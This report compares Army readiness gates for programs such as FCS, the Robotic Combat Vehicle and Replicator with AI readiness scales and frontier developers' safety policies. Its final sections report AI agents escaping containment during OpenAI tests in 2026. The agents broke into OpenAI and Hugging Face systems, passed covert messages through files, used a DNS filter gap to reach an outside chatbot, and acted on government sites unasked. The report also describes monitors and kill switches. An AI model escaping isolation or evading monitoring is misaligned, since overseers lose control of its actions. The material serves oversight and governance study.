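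Army officials asked GAO how equipment could meet most of its requirements and still be of so little use. GAO suggested that the original justification might be to blame, because the Army had analyzed whether a complete FCS brigade would fight better than other brigades but not what each item would add on its own. Burdens that the Army had not anticipated in the requirements, such as the kit's long start-up time, also outweighed some of the benefits.

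The small first order limited the loss. At GAO's price, the 81 kits cost about $65 million, and the Army learned of their weaknesses before equipping the other eight brigades. But the production limit did not apply to development. Between March and December 2010, the Army paid contractors more than $912 million for a second group of FCS systems, which it then decided not to pursue as a program.

### The Robotic Combat Vehicle

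The Army wanted the Robotic Combat Vehicle to scout ahead of manned vehicles and guard their flanks. Soldiers in the manned vehicles would steer it at first, and the Army hoped that better navigation software would eventually let one person control several. The Army's 2019 plan had three versions: an expendable light one of up to 10 tons, a medium one of 10 to 20 tons, and a heavy one of 20 to 30 tons.

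This time the Army started with experiments. In January 2020 it announced agreements with QinetiQ for four light prototypes and with Textron for four medium ones, and planned to use the results to decide whether a full program was feasible. It put off the medium version in 2023 and moved to a single common vehicle the next year. Four teams then competed to build it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025). The Army planned to choose one team in early 2025, order eight more prototypes, and decide on production in fiscal 2027.

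The software was less mature than the vehicles. After the Army assessed off-road autonomy software in June 2024, an official said that in this area "industry is nowhere near where people think." The Army's own software package, the Robotic Technology Kernel, also had development problems. Army officials conceded that soldiers would be able to use the first robots only for limited missions, but argued that the program could improve only by putting robots in the field. Companies complained that the Army was assembling a robot piece by piece without a clear plan for choosing the weapons, radios and other parts or fitting them together.

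In May 2025 the Army decided to stop development. An Army official gave the reason as price and choice of supplier, saying that the service did not want to depend on one company and pay almost $3 million per vehicle. Textron's Ripsaw M3 had won the competition but got no contract, according to the Military.com article *Is the Army’s Robotic Combat Vehicle Program Dead?*

That August, the Army asked companies for cheaper commercial vehicles. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* puts the limit at $650,000 each, less than a quarter of the earlier price. By December the Army had also ended work on its own autonomy software. According to Breaking Defense's *Possible cuts loom as Army streamlines ground vehicle autonomy efforts* (2025), the Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said it would match companies to particular missions because some were good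 at driving off-road and others on roads.

The prototypes exposed the software's weakness about three years before the planned production decision, as GAO had wanted separate demonstrations to do in FCS. But after more than five years of work the Army had no vehicle in production, and it stopped mainly because of price. A gate that checked only technical maturity would not have caught the price problem.

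### Replicator

In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a program to field multiple thousands of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The systems would be "attritable," meaning cheap enough that commanders could accept losing many of them. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office, ran the program.

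The Pentagon sought about $1 billion over three budget years for its Replicator initiative. The purchases included the Switchblade 600, a drone that flies into its target, and scouting drones and uncrewed boats. The Pentagon also hired seven companies to provide software for autonomy and for command and control, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

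Outsiders know little about what officials checked before buying. The Pentagon withheld most details for security reasons, and some members of Congress said they had trouble getting information. The radio station WJBC, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, said some of the systems were unfinished or only concepts when the Pentagon selected them.

Several current and former officials told DefenseScoop (2025) that Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems by its August 2025 deadline. The Pentagon classifies the exact number. If "hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 and the goal of "multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, the program delivered less than half of its goal. Officials also told MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, that thousands more were on contract, but systems on contract have not necessarily been delivered.

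Some of the equipment also performed poorly. WJBC reported that the program had software failures, unreliable hardware and manufacturing delays. Switchblades struggled against electronic warfare, which includes jamming, and cost roughly $100,000 each. The program's boats were ill-suited to long missions, a serious limit for a program aimed at the Pacific. The Pentagon also had difficulty getting drones from different companies to carry out missions together. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and no one has published test results like those for the infantry equipment.

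Replicator's supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that its more important purpose was to change how the Pentagon buys new technology. The program did get some drones to troops in two years, but secret purchases make it hard to check whether it changed the buying process.

The Pentagon then moved Replicator's drones to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group within Special Operations Command, as The Washington Times reported in November 2025. The Pentagon gave the second phase, for defending against small drones, to a separate task force. The first purchase under that phase came in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026).

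In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a larger organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to advance robotic and autonomous systems across the services. Each service will set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to set up the command late in 2027 (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for that work (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

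### Fast buying compared with FCS

Replicator was faster and cheaper than FCS. Troops received its first drones within two years, whereas the Army spent about $18 billion on FCS over six years without equipping an FCS brigade. Much of the difference came from what the Pentagon was buying. A unit can use a Switchblade drone even if Replicator's boats don't work, but an FCS vehicle depended on the network for survival. Buying quickly is less risky when each product is useful alone and commanders can accept losing it.

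The Pentagon had more trouble getting the parts to work together. Replicator had difficulty coordinating drones from several companies, a problem similar to the one with the FCS network, and the infantry brigades' network kit failed at the same job on a smaller scale. In all three later programs, software for communication, navigation or joint control was among the weakest parts.

A strict gate might have helped Replicator by excluding systems that were still concepts and by requiring that the Switchblade be tested against jamming before a large purchase. But if officials had applied one gate to the whole program, drones that were ready would have waited for unfinished software. A separate gate for each product, and another for joint control, would have avoided that delay.

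Another safeguard, used in the infantry program, is to buy a small first batch, test it with its intended users, and buy more only if it helps them. This approach caught problems that a maturity rating would have missed, since the network kit became very reliable but still was not useful. But it worked only because officials were willing to stop, and by then they had already paid for the first batch.

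These cases cannot show how much a strict maturity gate would have saved, because none of the three programs had to pass one. The closest example is the missile launcher, whose production decision waited for flight tests. Waiting kept the Army from producing a missile that failed too often, but by then most of the money had been spent on development.

Changes in leadership also make the outcomes hard to interpret. The Biden administration started Replicator, and the Trump administration reorganized it. The Army stopped the Robotic Combat Vehicle within days of Hegseth ordering it to overhaul its programs. Either program might have continued under its original leaders, even with the same equipment and test results.

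The evidence is also uneven. DOT&E published the infantry equipment's results next to requirements set in advance, so outsiders can check its judgments. The public record of the Robotic Combat Vehicle's 2024 software assessment consists mainly of officials' remarks, and even the number of drones delivered under Replicator is secret. A program with published tests can look worse than one without them because more of its failures are visible.

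## What do readiness scales made for AI measure?

Software was among the weakest parts of every robot program that followed FCS, and software that learns from data is even harder to rate. Since 2019, researchers have proposed several readiness scales for AI to replace or extend the TRL. These scales mostly measure how carefully a team has tested and documented a system for a stated purpose, and whether people are ready to use it. None of the scales' designers has shown that systems with higher ratings fail less often in use.

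### Why the original scale fits machine learning badly

TRLs work best for equipment that behaves the same way each time. If a gun fires safely in a realistic test, other guns built to the same drawings will probably do so too. In machine learning, engineers run an algorithm that adjusts a model until it performs well on a set of examples, so the model's behavior depends on those examples rather than on rules the engineers wrote.

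*Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes a drone whose vision software was trained only on summer images. The same drone, running the same code, may be ready in July but not in January. A TRL does not record what the training data covered.

A language model also usually chooses its words partly at random, so it may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. A single successful demonstration therefore proves little. A model that is right 90 percent of the time will usually pass a one-question demonstration, but it has only about a 12 percent chance of answering 20 questions without an error.

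A model's performance can also change with conditions. Mechanical systems usually fail in predictable ways, according to Browne and Bailey, but it is hard to predict when a model will fail. A target-recognition system could reach TRL 7 after a field test in clear weather and then fail in fog.

A model can become less reliable when nobody has altered it. Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Technology readiness levels for machine learning systems*, give the example of software that helps pathologists examine tissue. If pathologists start using it mainly on their hardest slides, the images will differ from those it was trained on. A model's readiness can therefore fall because people use it differently, whereas FCS ratings usually fell because officials had changed a design or a definition.

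Many medical models have never reached reliable use. Lavin and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 studies that applied machine learning to Covid-19. The reviewers found that none of the models were fit for clinical use, because of flawed methods or bias.

### A review at every level

Lavin and colleagues, who include researchers from universities, NASA and technology companies, adapted the TRL to machine learning. Their scale has ten levels, and a project moves up only after a review.

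| Level | What the team must produce | What reviewers check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An idea with sound mathematics | Whether it is valid and might be new or useful |
| 1 | Small experiments on sample data | Scientific rigor |
| 2 | Tests in simulated conditions, and written requirements | Whether the results support the research claims |
| 3 | Prototype code that others can maintain | Software practices and interfaces |
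| 4 | A trial on real data for a possible application | Usefulness, privacy and security |
| 5 | A working capability to hand over to product engineers | Completed research tests and draft product requirements |
| 6 | Product-quality code | Code quality and legal compliance |
| 7 | A model connected to the larger system | Data handling and the set of tests |
| 8 | The final system, tested in expected conditions | Every requirement, before a decision to deploy |
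| 9 | A deployed system with monitoring | Whether to send it back, at regular intervals |

The levels on this scale do not correspond one-to-one with TRLs. In *RAIL*, Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez (2026) match level 5 to TRL 6, and levels 6 and 7 both to TRL 7.

Each project has a TRL card, a running record of its data sources, software versions, assumptions and ethical concerns. The card matters most when researchers hand a model to product engineers who did not choose the data. For the recycling app that Lavin and colleagues describe, the product team learned from cards from earlier stages that some kinds of trash were rare in the images.

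Projects can also move down the scale, which Lavin and colleagues call a switchback. Reviewers may send a project back for more tests, or the team may discover a gap and return to research. If engineers change any part of a deployed system, the system must go back to level 7 or earlier. By contrast, the Army stopped tracking an FCS technology once it had reached TRL 6.

A system takes the rating of its least mature part, as in GAO's rule for groups of technologies. The recycling app contained several models and relied on corrections from users. If one model became slightly worse, users might correct its mistakes and hide the decline until an unusual image made the app fail. A rating for the whole app might not reflect that weakness. But rating each part does not assess the connections between parts, so the integration tests at level 7 are also necessary.

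Lavin and colleagues call their approach "proven" and support this claim with accounts of their own projects. In one, physicists and machine learning researchers had to connect new software to a particle simulator with a million lines of code. The team planned the connection early and found a way to control the simulator's random choices without rewriting the simulator. Lavin and colleagues credit the early reviews, which is plausible, but they do not compare the project with similar ones that had no such reviews. They also do not report how often systems failed after passing each level. GAO's comparison of weapon programs was small, but it included programs that had not followed GAO's advice.

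### How general is the task?

In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission's monitoring service of the same name, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) kept the nine TRLs but rated several versions of each technology, from the narrowest to the most general. They plotted readiness against generality. For example, a robot vacuum that cleans only floors had reached TRL 9, but a robot that could clean a whole house, moving objects and working around people and pets, would rate lower.

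| Technology | Easiest automatic version | TRL in 2022 | Most general version | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | A fixed set of voice commands | 9 | Native-level understanding in any conditions | 1 to 3 |
| Machine translation | Rough translation | 9 | High-quality translation of any text | 1 |

Each version received the highest technology readiness level that any company or research team had reached. The ratings were based on published literature rather than new tests, and a panel of specialists reviewed them.

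They concluded that only narrow uses had reached high readiness. This result comes partly from how they drew the charts. Each more general version includes all the narrower ones, so readiness can never rise as generality increases. The useful information is where the line drops and by how much.

The ratings were a poor guide to how soon general AI systems would arrive. In 2022 Martínez-Plumed and colleagues placed models that combined text with images or sound at TRL 3 to 5, and models with common sense and high-level reasoning at TRL 1 to 3. By 2026 companies were selling general models that handle text, images and audio, write software and solve hard mathematical problems. The ratings may have been right at the time, because a TRL measures what engineers have shown so far, not how long the next step will take. But officials who took a low TRL to mean a technology was far off would have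 had little time to prepare.

### Five minimums

Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, proposed an AI Readiness Level for national security. Vasquez and colleagues report that the defense experts interviewed for the framework considered the TRL ineffective for AI. Under the new scale, a system can advance only if it meets a minimum in each of five areas. Browne and Bailey define them in their 2025 paper:

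- **Alignment:** the system's goals and outputs match what commanders intend, within legal and ethical limits.
- **Justified confidence:** test evidence shows that the system works reliably, and evaluators know how it fails.
- **Governance:** people are accountable for the system, track its versions, monitor it and can shut it down.
- **Human readiness:** operators and commanders know how to use the system and when to doubt it.
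- **Data readiness:** the training and test data cover the conditions in which the military will use the system.

The term "justified confidence" comes from *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, a 2021 chapter by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which advised the US government. The chapter warned that leaders would not adopt AI systems that routinely failed to work as designed.

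Vasquez and colleagues report that some commercially mature systems at TRL 9 scored only 1 on the new scale. However, Browne and colleagues describe the systems they rated as hypothetical. The low scores illustrate what the scale penalizes, but they cannot show that real products with such scores perform badly.

The 2025 paper applies the five minimums to combat systems and explains how evaluators could check them. For alignment, testers would try to provoke forbidden actions, and a system that took any would fail. For justified confidence, evaluators might need thousands of simulated missions. To be 95 percent confident that a system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 cases in a row without an error. Those cases must also resemble real use, so testers would learn little about how a system performs in fog from 3,000 tests in clear weather.

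Browne and Bailey do not set a passing error rate, because the tolerable rate depends on whether the system controls a weapon or only advises a person. They admit that governance reviews can become box-checking and that assessors may have to judge human readiness subjectively. They would also let an urgently needed system deploy with one area only partly ready, if commanders knew about the gap. The Pentagon reasoned similarly when it approved the first production run of FCS equipment in 2009.

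The paper does not test the ratings on a real system. Browne and Bailey argue that evaluators could start with existing tools and recommend that an independent team assign the ratings.

### One assistant on two scales

A made-up example shows where the plain TRL and the five minimums give different results. A company sells a general AI assistant that millions of office workers use, so it is at TRL 9 for office work. An army unit wants its mechanics to use the assistant for advice on repairing trucks.

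A careful assessor would treat truck repair as a new use and ask for new evidence rather than carry over the TRL 9. The unit therefore runs a one-month trial in a working repair shop, where the assistant correctly answers 380 of the mechanics' 400 questions. Since the assistant has now worked in an operational environment, the assessor could reasonably give it TRL 7.

| Area | What evaluators find | Meets the minimum? |
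|---|---|---|
| Alignment | In 3 of 200 attempts, testers got the assistant to explain how to skip a required brake check | No |
| Justified confidence | It answered 95 percent of questions correctly, but only in summer and for one truck model | No |
| Governance | The company updates the assistant without notice, and nobody in the unit records its errors | No |
| Human readiness | Mechanics learned to check each answer against the manual, and they did | Yes |
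| Data readiness | The company cannot say whether the training data included the army's repair manuals | No |

The assistant passes only one of the five areas, and its TRL of 7 cannot make up for failing the other four. The unit would have to fix all four before relying on the assistant.

A good TRL assessor would have caught some of these problems by asking for tests in winter and on other truck models. But the TRL definitions do not cover who controls updates or whether mechanics know when to distrust an answer. If the company replaced the underlying model the day after the trial, the assistant's recorded TRL would still be 7. Under Lavin and colleagues' rule, the change would send the system back for integration tests.

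Requiring a system to meet every minimum also makes it more likely that a sound system will fail. Suppose a system meets all five minimums, but evaluators have a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing it in each area. If those mistakes are independent, the system has a 41 percent chance of failing at least once. Averaging the five scores would reduce such errors, but strong test results could then offset missing governance.

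### Letting software assign the ratings

Expert panels are slow and their members often disagree, so Vasquez and colleagues built software to assign ratings from a written description of a project. They also call their nine-level scale an AI Readiness Level, but it is separate from the defense scale. It combines ideas from AI Watch, Lavin and colleagues, and an earlier set of measures for data and algorithms.

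The software uses a language model in several separate roles. In one role, the model assigns a level according to where the project's tests took place. In six others, it looks for one kind of weakness each: unclear goals, missing data, poor data quality, legal problems, missing expert knowledge or a poorly tested algorithm. A serious weakness caps the rating at 6 or 4. Ordinary program code then combines the results:

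**Rating = the lowest of the test level, the six caps, and 7 if the use is regulated but has no certification**

The model's last role is to review the result, which it may lower but never raise. Vasquez and colleagues added this limit because a model making one overall judgment tended to let impressive results outweigh a stated weakness.

They tested the software on ten graduate theses, using four combinations of scale and method. The average rating ranged from 4.5 for the new software to 6.2 for a single model applying the AI Watch version of the TRL. One thesis, on detecting tomatoes, received ratings of 4, 7, 5 and 4. The new software gave it a 4 because, according to the thesis, some classes were much rarer than others in its real test images. The AI Watch method gave another thesis TRL 7 because the thesis's software had reconstructed a single object with a real camera.

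A rating of 7 seems too high for student work of this kind, but no experts had rated the theses, so the trial could not measure accuracy. Vasquez and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which a language model matched expert ratings exactly for four of eight prototypes and came within one level for three more. Even perfect agreement with experts would not show that their ratings predict failures.

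The software also ignores any weakness that the project description does not mention. Vasquez and colleagues chose this rule because the software has only that description to work from. The rule may suit student theses, but at a deployment gate it would reward developers for leaving weaknesses out. A human assessor could ask for the missing evidence.

### Rating the instructions

*Prompt Readiness Levels (PRL)* (Guinard, 2026) applies a nine-level scale to prompts, the instructions given to a language model. Levels 1 to 3 cover the task and a first test, levels 4 to 6 cover reliability, and levels 7 to 9 cover security, integration and monitored use. The prompt also receives a score out of 100 in five areas: reliability, resistance to confusing input, safety and legal compliance, record-keeping, and cost. To reach a level, it needs a high enough weighted average and a minimum score in each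 area.

In Guinard's example, a prompt needs 65 overall and at least 60 for safety and compliance to reach level 4. The prompt scores 68 and 62. If its safety and compliance score dropped to 55, its overall score would still be about 67 with equal weights, but it would fail.

Guinard reports no data on whether highly rated prompts cause fewer problems, and leaves open how to set the thresholds for different industries. Because the scale rates prompts, not models, a prompt's rating may become outdated when the developer updates the model. Guinard lists changing models among the unsolved problems.

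### A general model with no single use

A company that builds a product on a general model can use these scales, because it knows what the product is for. A hospital could write requirements for a system that summarizes patient notes, test it on real notes and send it back for review when the model changes. The developer of the general model has a harder problem, because it cannot list everything people will ask the model to do.

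The AI Watch charts treat generality as part of readiness, but they do not solve this problem. Their method works best when each version of a technology includes the one before it. A general assistant's uses have no such order, because giving legal advice is neither a broader nor a narrower task than writing software. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that some technologies do not fit easily on a single scale of generality.

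Vasquez and colleagues rate a system at the level of generality claimed for it. An assistant advertised for any task would therefore receive a low rating until its developer had evidence for that broad claim. The developer could raise the rating by claiming only three tested uses, but users could still ask the same model for anything else. The narrower claim would reduce the risk only if safeguards also restricted what users could do.

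Developers could still borrow some of the procedures, such as retesting a model after every change, basing the overall result on the weakest area, and having an independent team assign the ratings. Browne and Bailey's questions about governance and human readiness also apply to a general model, although they designed their framework for narrow systems.

The most serious limitation is that these scales generally treat greater ability as greater readiness. A model that reliably finds security flaws in software would rate highly for that task, even though criminals could use the same ability to break into computers. The alignment minimum might catch a system that disobeys its commanders, but Browne and Bailey assume that the people giving the orders have legitimate aims. Some users of a publicly released model will have illegitimate aims, so its developer also needs to measure how much harm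 the model could help them do, which is the starting point for developers' own frameworks.

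## How do frontier AI developers decide when to deploy?

Frontier AI developers decide for themselves when to deploy a model, under safety policies that they write and can change. Unlike a high TRL, a high rating under these policies is a reason to hold a model back, because it means the model could help someone do serious harm and the developer must add safeguards before releasing it. The policies cover release better than earlier stages of development. In 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused training twice after its models got out of closed environments, and it had never planned to release the model chiefly responsible for the first escape. Outside bodies mostly receive reports about these decisions, although European Union law also lets a regulator take a model off the market.

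### From a dangerous ability to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's own approach, with two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. When OpenAI (2026) published the second document in May, it called the *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach.

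Developers begin by listing dangers. The governance document covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation of the public, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down. OpenAI is concerned with severe harm, such as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

For each danger, the company then describes levels of ability. These are its tiers for two of them, in shortened form:

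| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers what public sources offer, or material help with known methods of attack | Offers little more than a search engine, or minor help to experts |
| 2 | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws | Gives a novice meaningful help in making a known weapon |
| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process with laboratory tools and no human help |

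The tiers for loss of control are mostly exploratory. OpenAI has no tiers for manipulation because it thinks monitoring after release may handle that risk better than testing before release.

Next, staff test the model on substitutes for real attacks, such as practice problems, because they cannot let it attack a real power grid. They decide beforehand what score would suggest that the model has reached a higher tier. A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails easy hacking exercises probably cannot break into a well-defended bank, but a model that solves them all might still fail against the bank. High scores therefore lead to slower and more expensive checks by human experts and outside testers.

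A low score proves little if the testers did not get the model's best performance. Users may later find better instructions or connect the model to better tools, so OpenAI treats the result of a single round of testing as a minimum estimate of what the model can do. It has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. In August 2026, it concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and it confirmed the rating on September 1 after further tests. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this was the first model the company had placed at that level.

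The rating determines which safeguards the model needs. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model at High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Staff estimate the risk that remains with the safeguards in place and judge whether it is acceptable. OpenAI has no formula for this judgment and describes it as "holistic."

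An internal group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, then recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. If the company accepts the risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. It reconsiders its most capable models at least every six months, but may skip this if, for example, it expects to release a stronger model within a month.

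### Who decides, and what can they waive?

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a looser policy. The table compares both companies' policies with the Pentagon's Milestone B as it stood when FCS passed it.

| Question | Milestone B in 2003 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates the technology? | The program, with a check by outside experts | Company staff, sometimes with outside experts | Company staff, with outside reviewers for some reports |
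| Who makes the decision? | The Pentagon's top acquisition official | Company leaders | The company |
| What evidence did the rules fix in advance? | A prototype that works in a relevant environment | Test scores that suggest a threshold, followed by a judgment | Few specific tests; a strong argument that the risk is low |
| What happens if the evidence falls short? | The official can send the program back, attach conditions or approve it anyway | No deployment until more safeguards reduce the risk | The company explains whether it thinks the benefits justify the risk |

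The Pentagon official was at least formally separate from the contractors who would profit from approval. At the AI companies, the leaders who make safety decisions are also responsible for sales. On paper, OpenAI's rule for a failed test is stricter than the Pentagon's was, but OpenAI itself decides whether a model has failed.

Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety measures kept the risk below acceptable levels. In February 2026 it loosened this commitment, replacing it with a list of what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It wrote of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

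The difference is large for new biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, recommends that developers make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get around a model's restrictions or misuse a stolen copy. That would probably require security at about the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale for protecting AI models. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise governments on how to detect such threats early.

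Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one careful company stops while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. It acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. Some of its commitments also apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are taking the same precautions, which depends on being able to check what they do.

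Critics disagree about how much was lost. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi argues that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped to develop the idea of such policies in 2023, explains that one original goal was to force companies to work urgently on safeguards by having them promise not to train a model until the safeguards were ready. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research center on AI governance, prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, but fears that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

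Outsiders could tell when Anthropic had broken the promise, an advantage the present policy lacks. The company now publishes Risk Reports that explain its reasoning and aims to have independent reviewers examine them. Readers therefore learn more about the risks than before, though GovAI notes that most of the information still comes from the company.

Anthropic also says that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. An exception is its threshold for automated AI research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The company would also treat the threshold as crossed if AI progress ran at double its normal rate and automation was a plausible cause. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make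 their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). An outsider with the right data could check that figure, but deciding whether automation caused it requires judgment.

Both companies change their rules often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, and the May 2026 version revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dated from December 2023, because the document no longer fitted its models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) traces the decision to Astra's possible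 Critical rating and to an incident in July.

Google DeepMind follows a similar process. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it calls its thresholds critical capability levels. When a model reaches one, staff prepare a safety case, and an internal governance body must judge the case adequate before the company releases the model. That version extended the reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

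### How the pauses of 2026 came about

During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, OpenAI ran models with reduced safeguards to measure their full capabilities. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they exchanged messages by writing files to an internal software service, which they also used to reach the internet.

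OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. In response, OpenAI paused about two weeks of the training that prepares models for deployment and put its largest planned training run on hold. It also began requiring a new monitoring system for all reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The system checks all the text a model produces and is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Constantin reports that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing needed.

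A pre-release review would not have covered the July model, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The capability thresholds did have some effect that summer, since the other reason for the August pause was the finding that Astra might be Critical. But a threshold can prompt precautions only if someone rates the model correctly, and OpenAI had misjudged the model that escaped.

A smaller escape led to the September pause. On September 20, an agent was working on a training task that involved searching for information. It found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses, and used it to send a question to a chatbot outside the company. A monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped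 it by hand, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

OpenAI announced the pause on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. OpenAI's incident report nevertheless links the pause to the September 20 escape.

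OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). According to TechSpot, OpenAI planned to validate its fixes and run more simulated attacks before resuming, and to abandon the model involved and start a new training run. OpenAI itself judged when it had met these conditions.

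Later tests supported the decision to keep working on containment. In *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 23, OpenAI describes having its strongest models attack the new barriers. They found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines (simulated computers that keep a program apart from the real one), new routes to the internet, and ways to pass messages between tasks meant to be separate. OpenAI was better off finding these weaknesses in its own tests, but the results also show how hard it is to prove that a barrier will hold against a stronger model.

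### A review before each wider use

On November 18, OpenAI set out a new approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. 日本時事新聞, a Japanese news site, gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages and requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
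|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments, for training and testing | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | At work by OpenAI's staff, outside isolation | Training in good behavior, filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Anywhere, by customers and the public | Training in good behavior, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI isolates models during research because it does not yet trust their training in good behavior to prevent harm. Models in research may not have finished that training. Researchers also use them in larger groups than customers do. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. Nobody can watch each step of such a run, so the company now trains frontier models without an internet connection.

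OpenAI calls the move to staff use a major change in risk. A model that was isolated can now reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages, OpenAI's source code and some of its internal systems. Before the move, testers look for particular failures, such as evading security limits, and replay records of past programming work to see how the model tends to behave. They also check how easy the model is to monitor, since one that writes down its intention to cheat while it reasons is easier to catch.

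Before a public release, OpenAI runs more tests and publishes the results in a report called a system card. For its most capable models, it also brings in outside testers. Staff review alerts from internal use for any change in the model's behavior. Employees' use is thus the first test in real conditions, much as soldiers' use was for the Army's infantry equipment, but a failure could also damage the systems the company uses to build its next model. OpenAI has described one model that often kept looking for ways around a security barrier that blocked its work, whereas earlier models would stop and ask the user.

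Anthropic conducts its own review before staff use a model. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on that process and covers some unreleased models.

OpenAI built a central system called Control Room to stop models quickly. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room itself fails. On September 20, the run ended just over two and a half hours after the alert. With a 35-second halt and the same three-minute response, it would have ended less than four minutes after the alert if the person who saw the alert had immediately decided to stop it. The faster halt would not have shortened the wait of up to 15 minutes before the alert.

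OpenAI has also begun to ask for safety cases. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases like those in aviation and nuclear power, but the company calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to foresee how new abilities will appear in AI models.

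The section of Anthropic's August report on misaligned models, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, is structured much like a safety case. It rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act in secret and that harm from known misbehavior is likely to be low. The report also lists reasons the argument could be wrong, such as that the models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Compared with a TRL, this kind of argument makes weak steps easier to see, but it has no fixed standard for how strong each step must be.

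### Releases that companies held back

Anthropic provides the clearest case of a delayed release. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on November 30, 2026, that it had paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development. The pause applies to general release, so it leaves room for limited uses.

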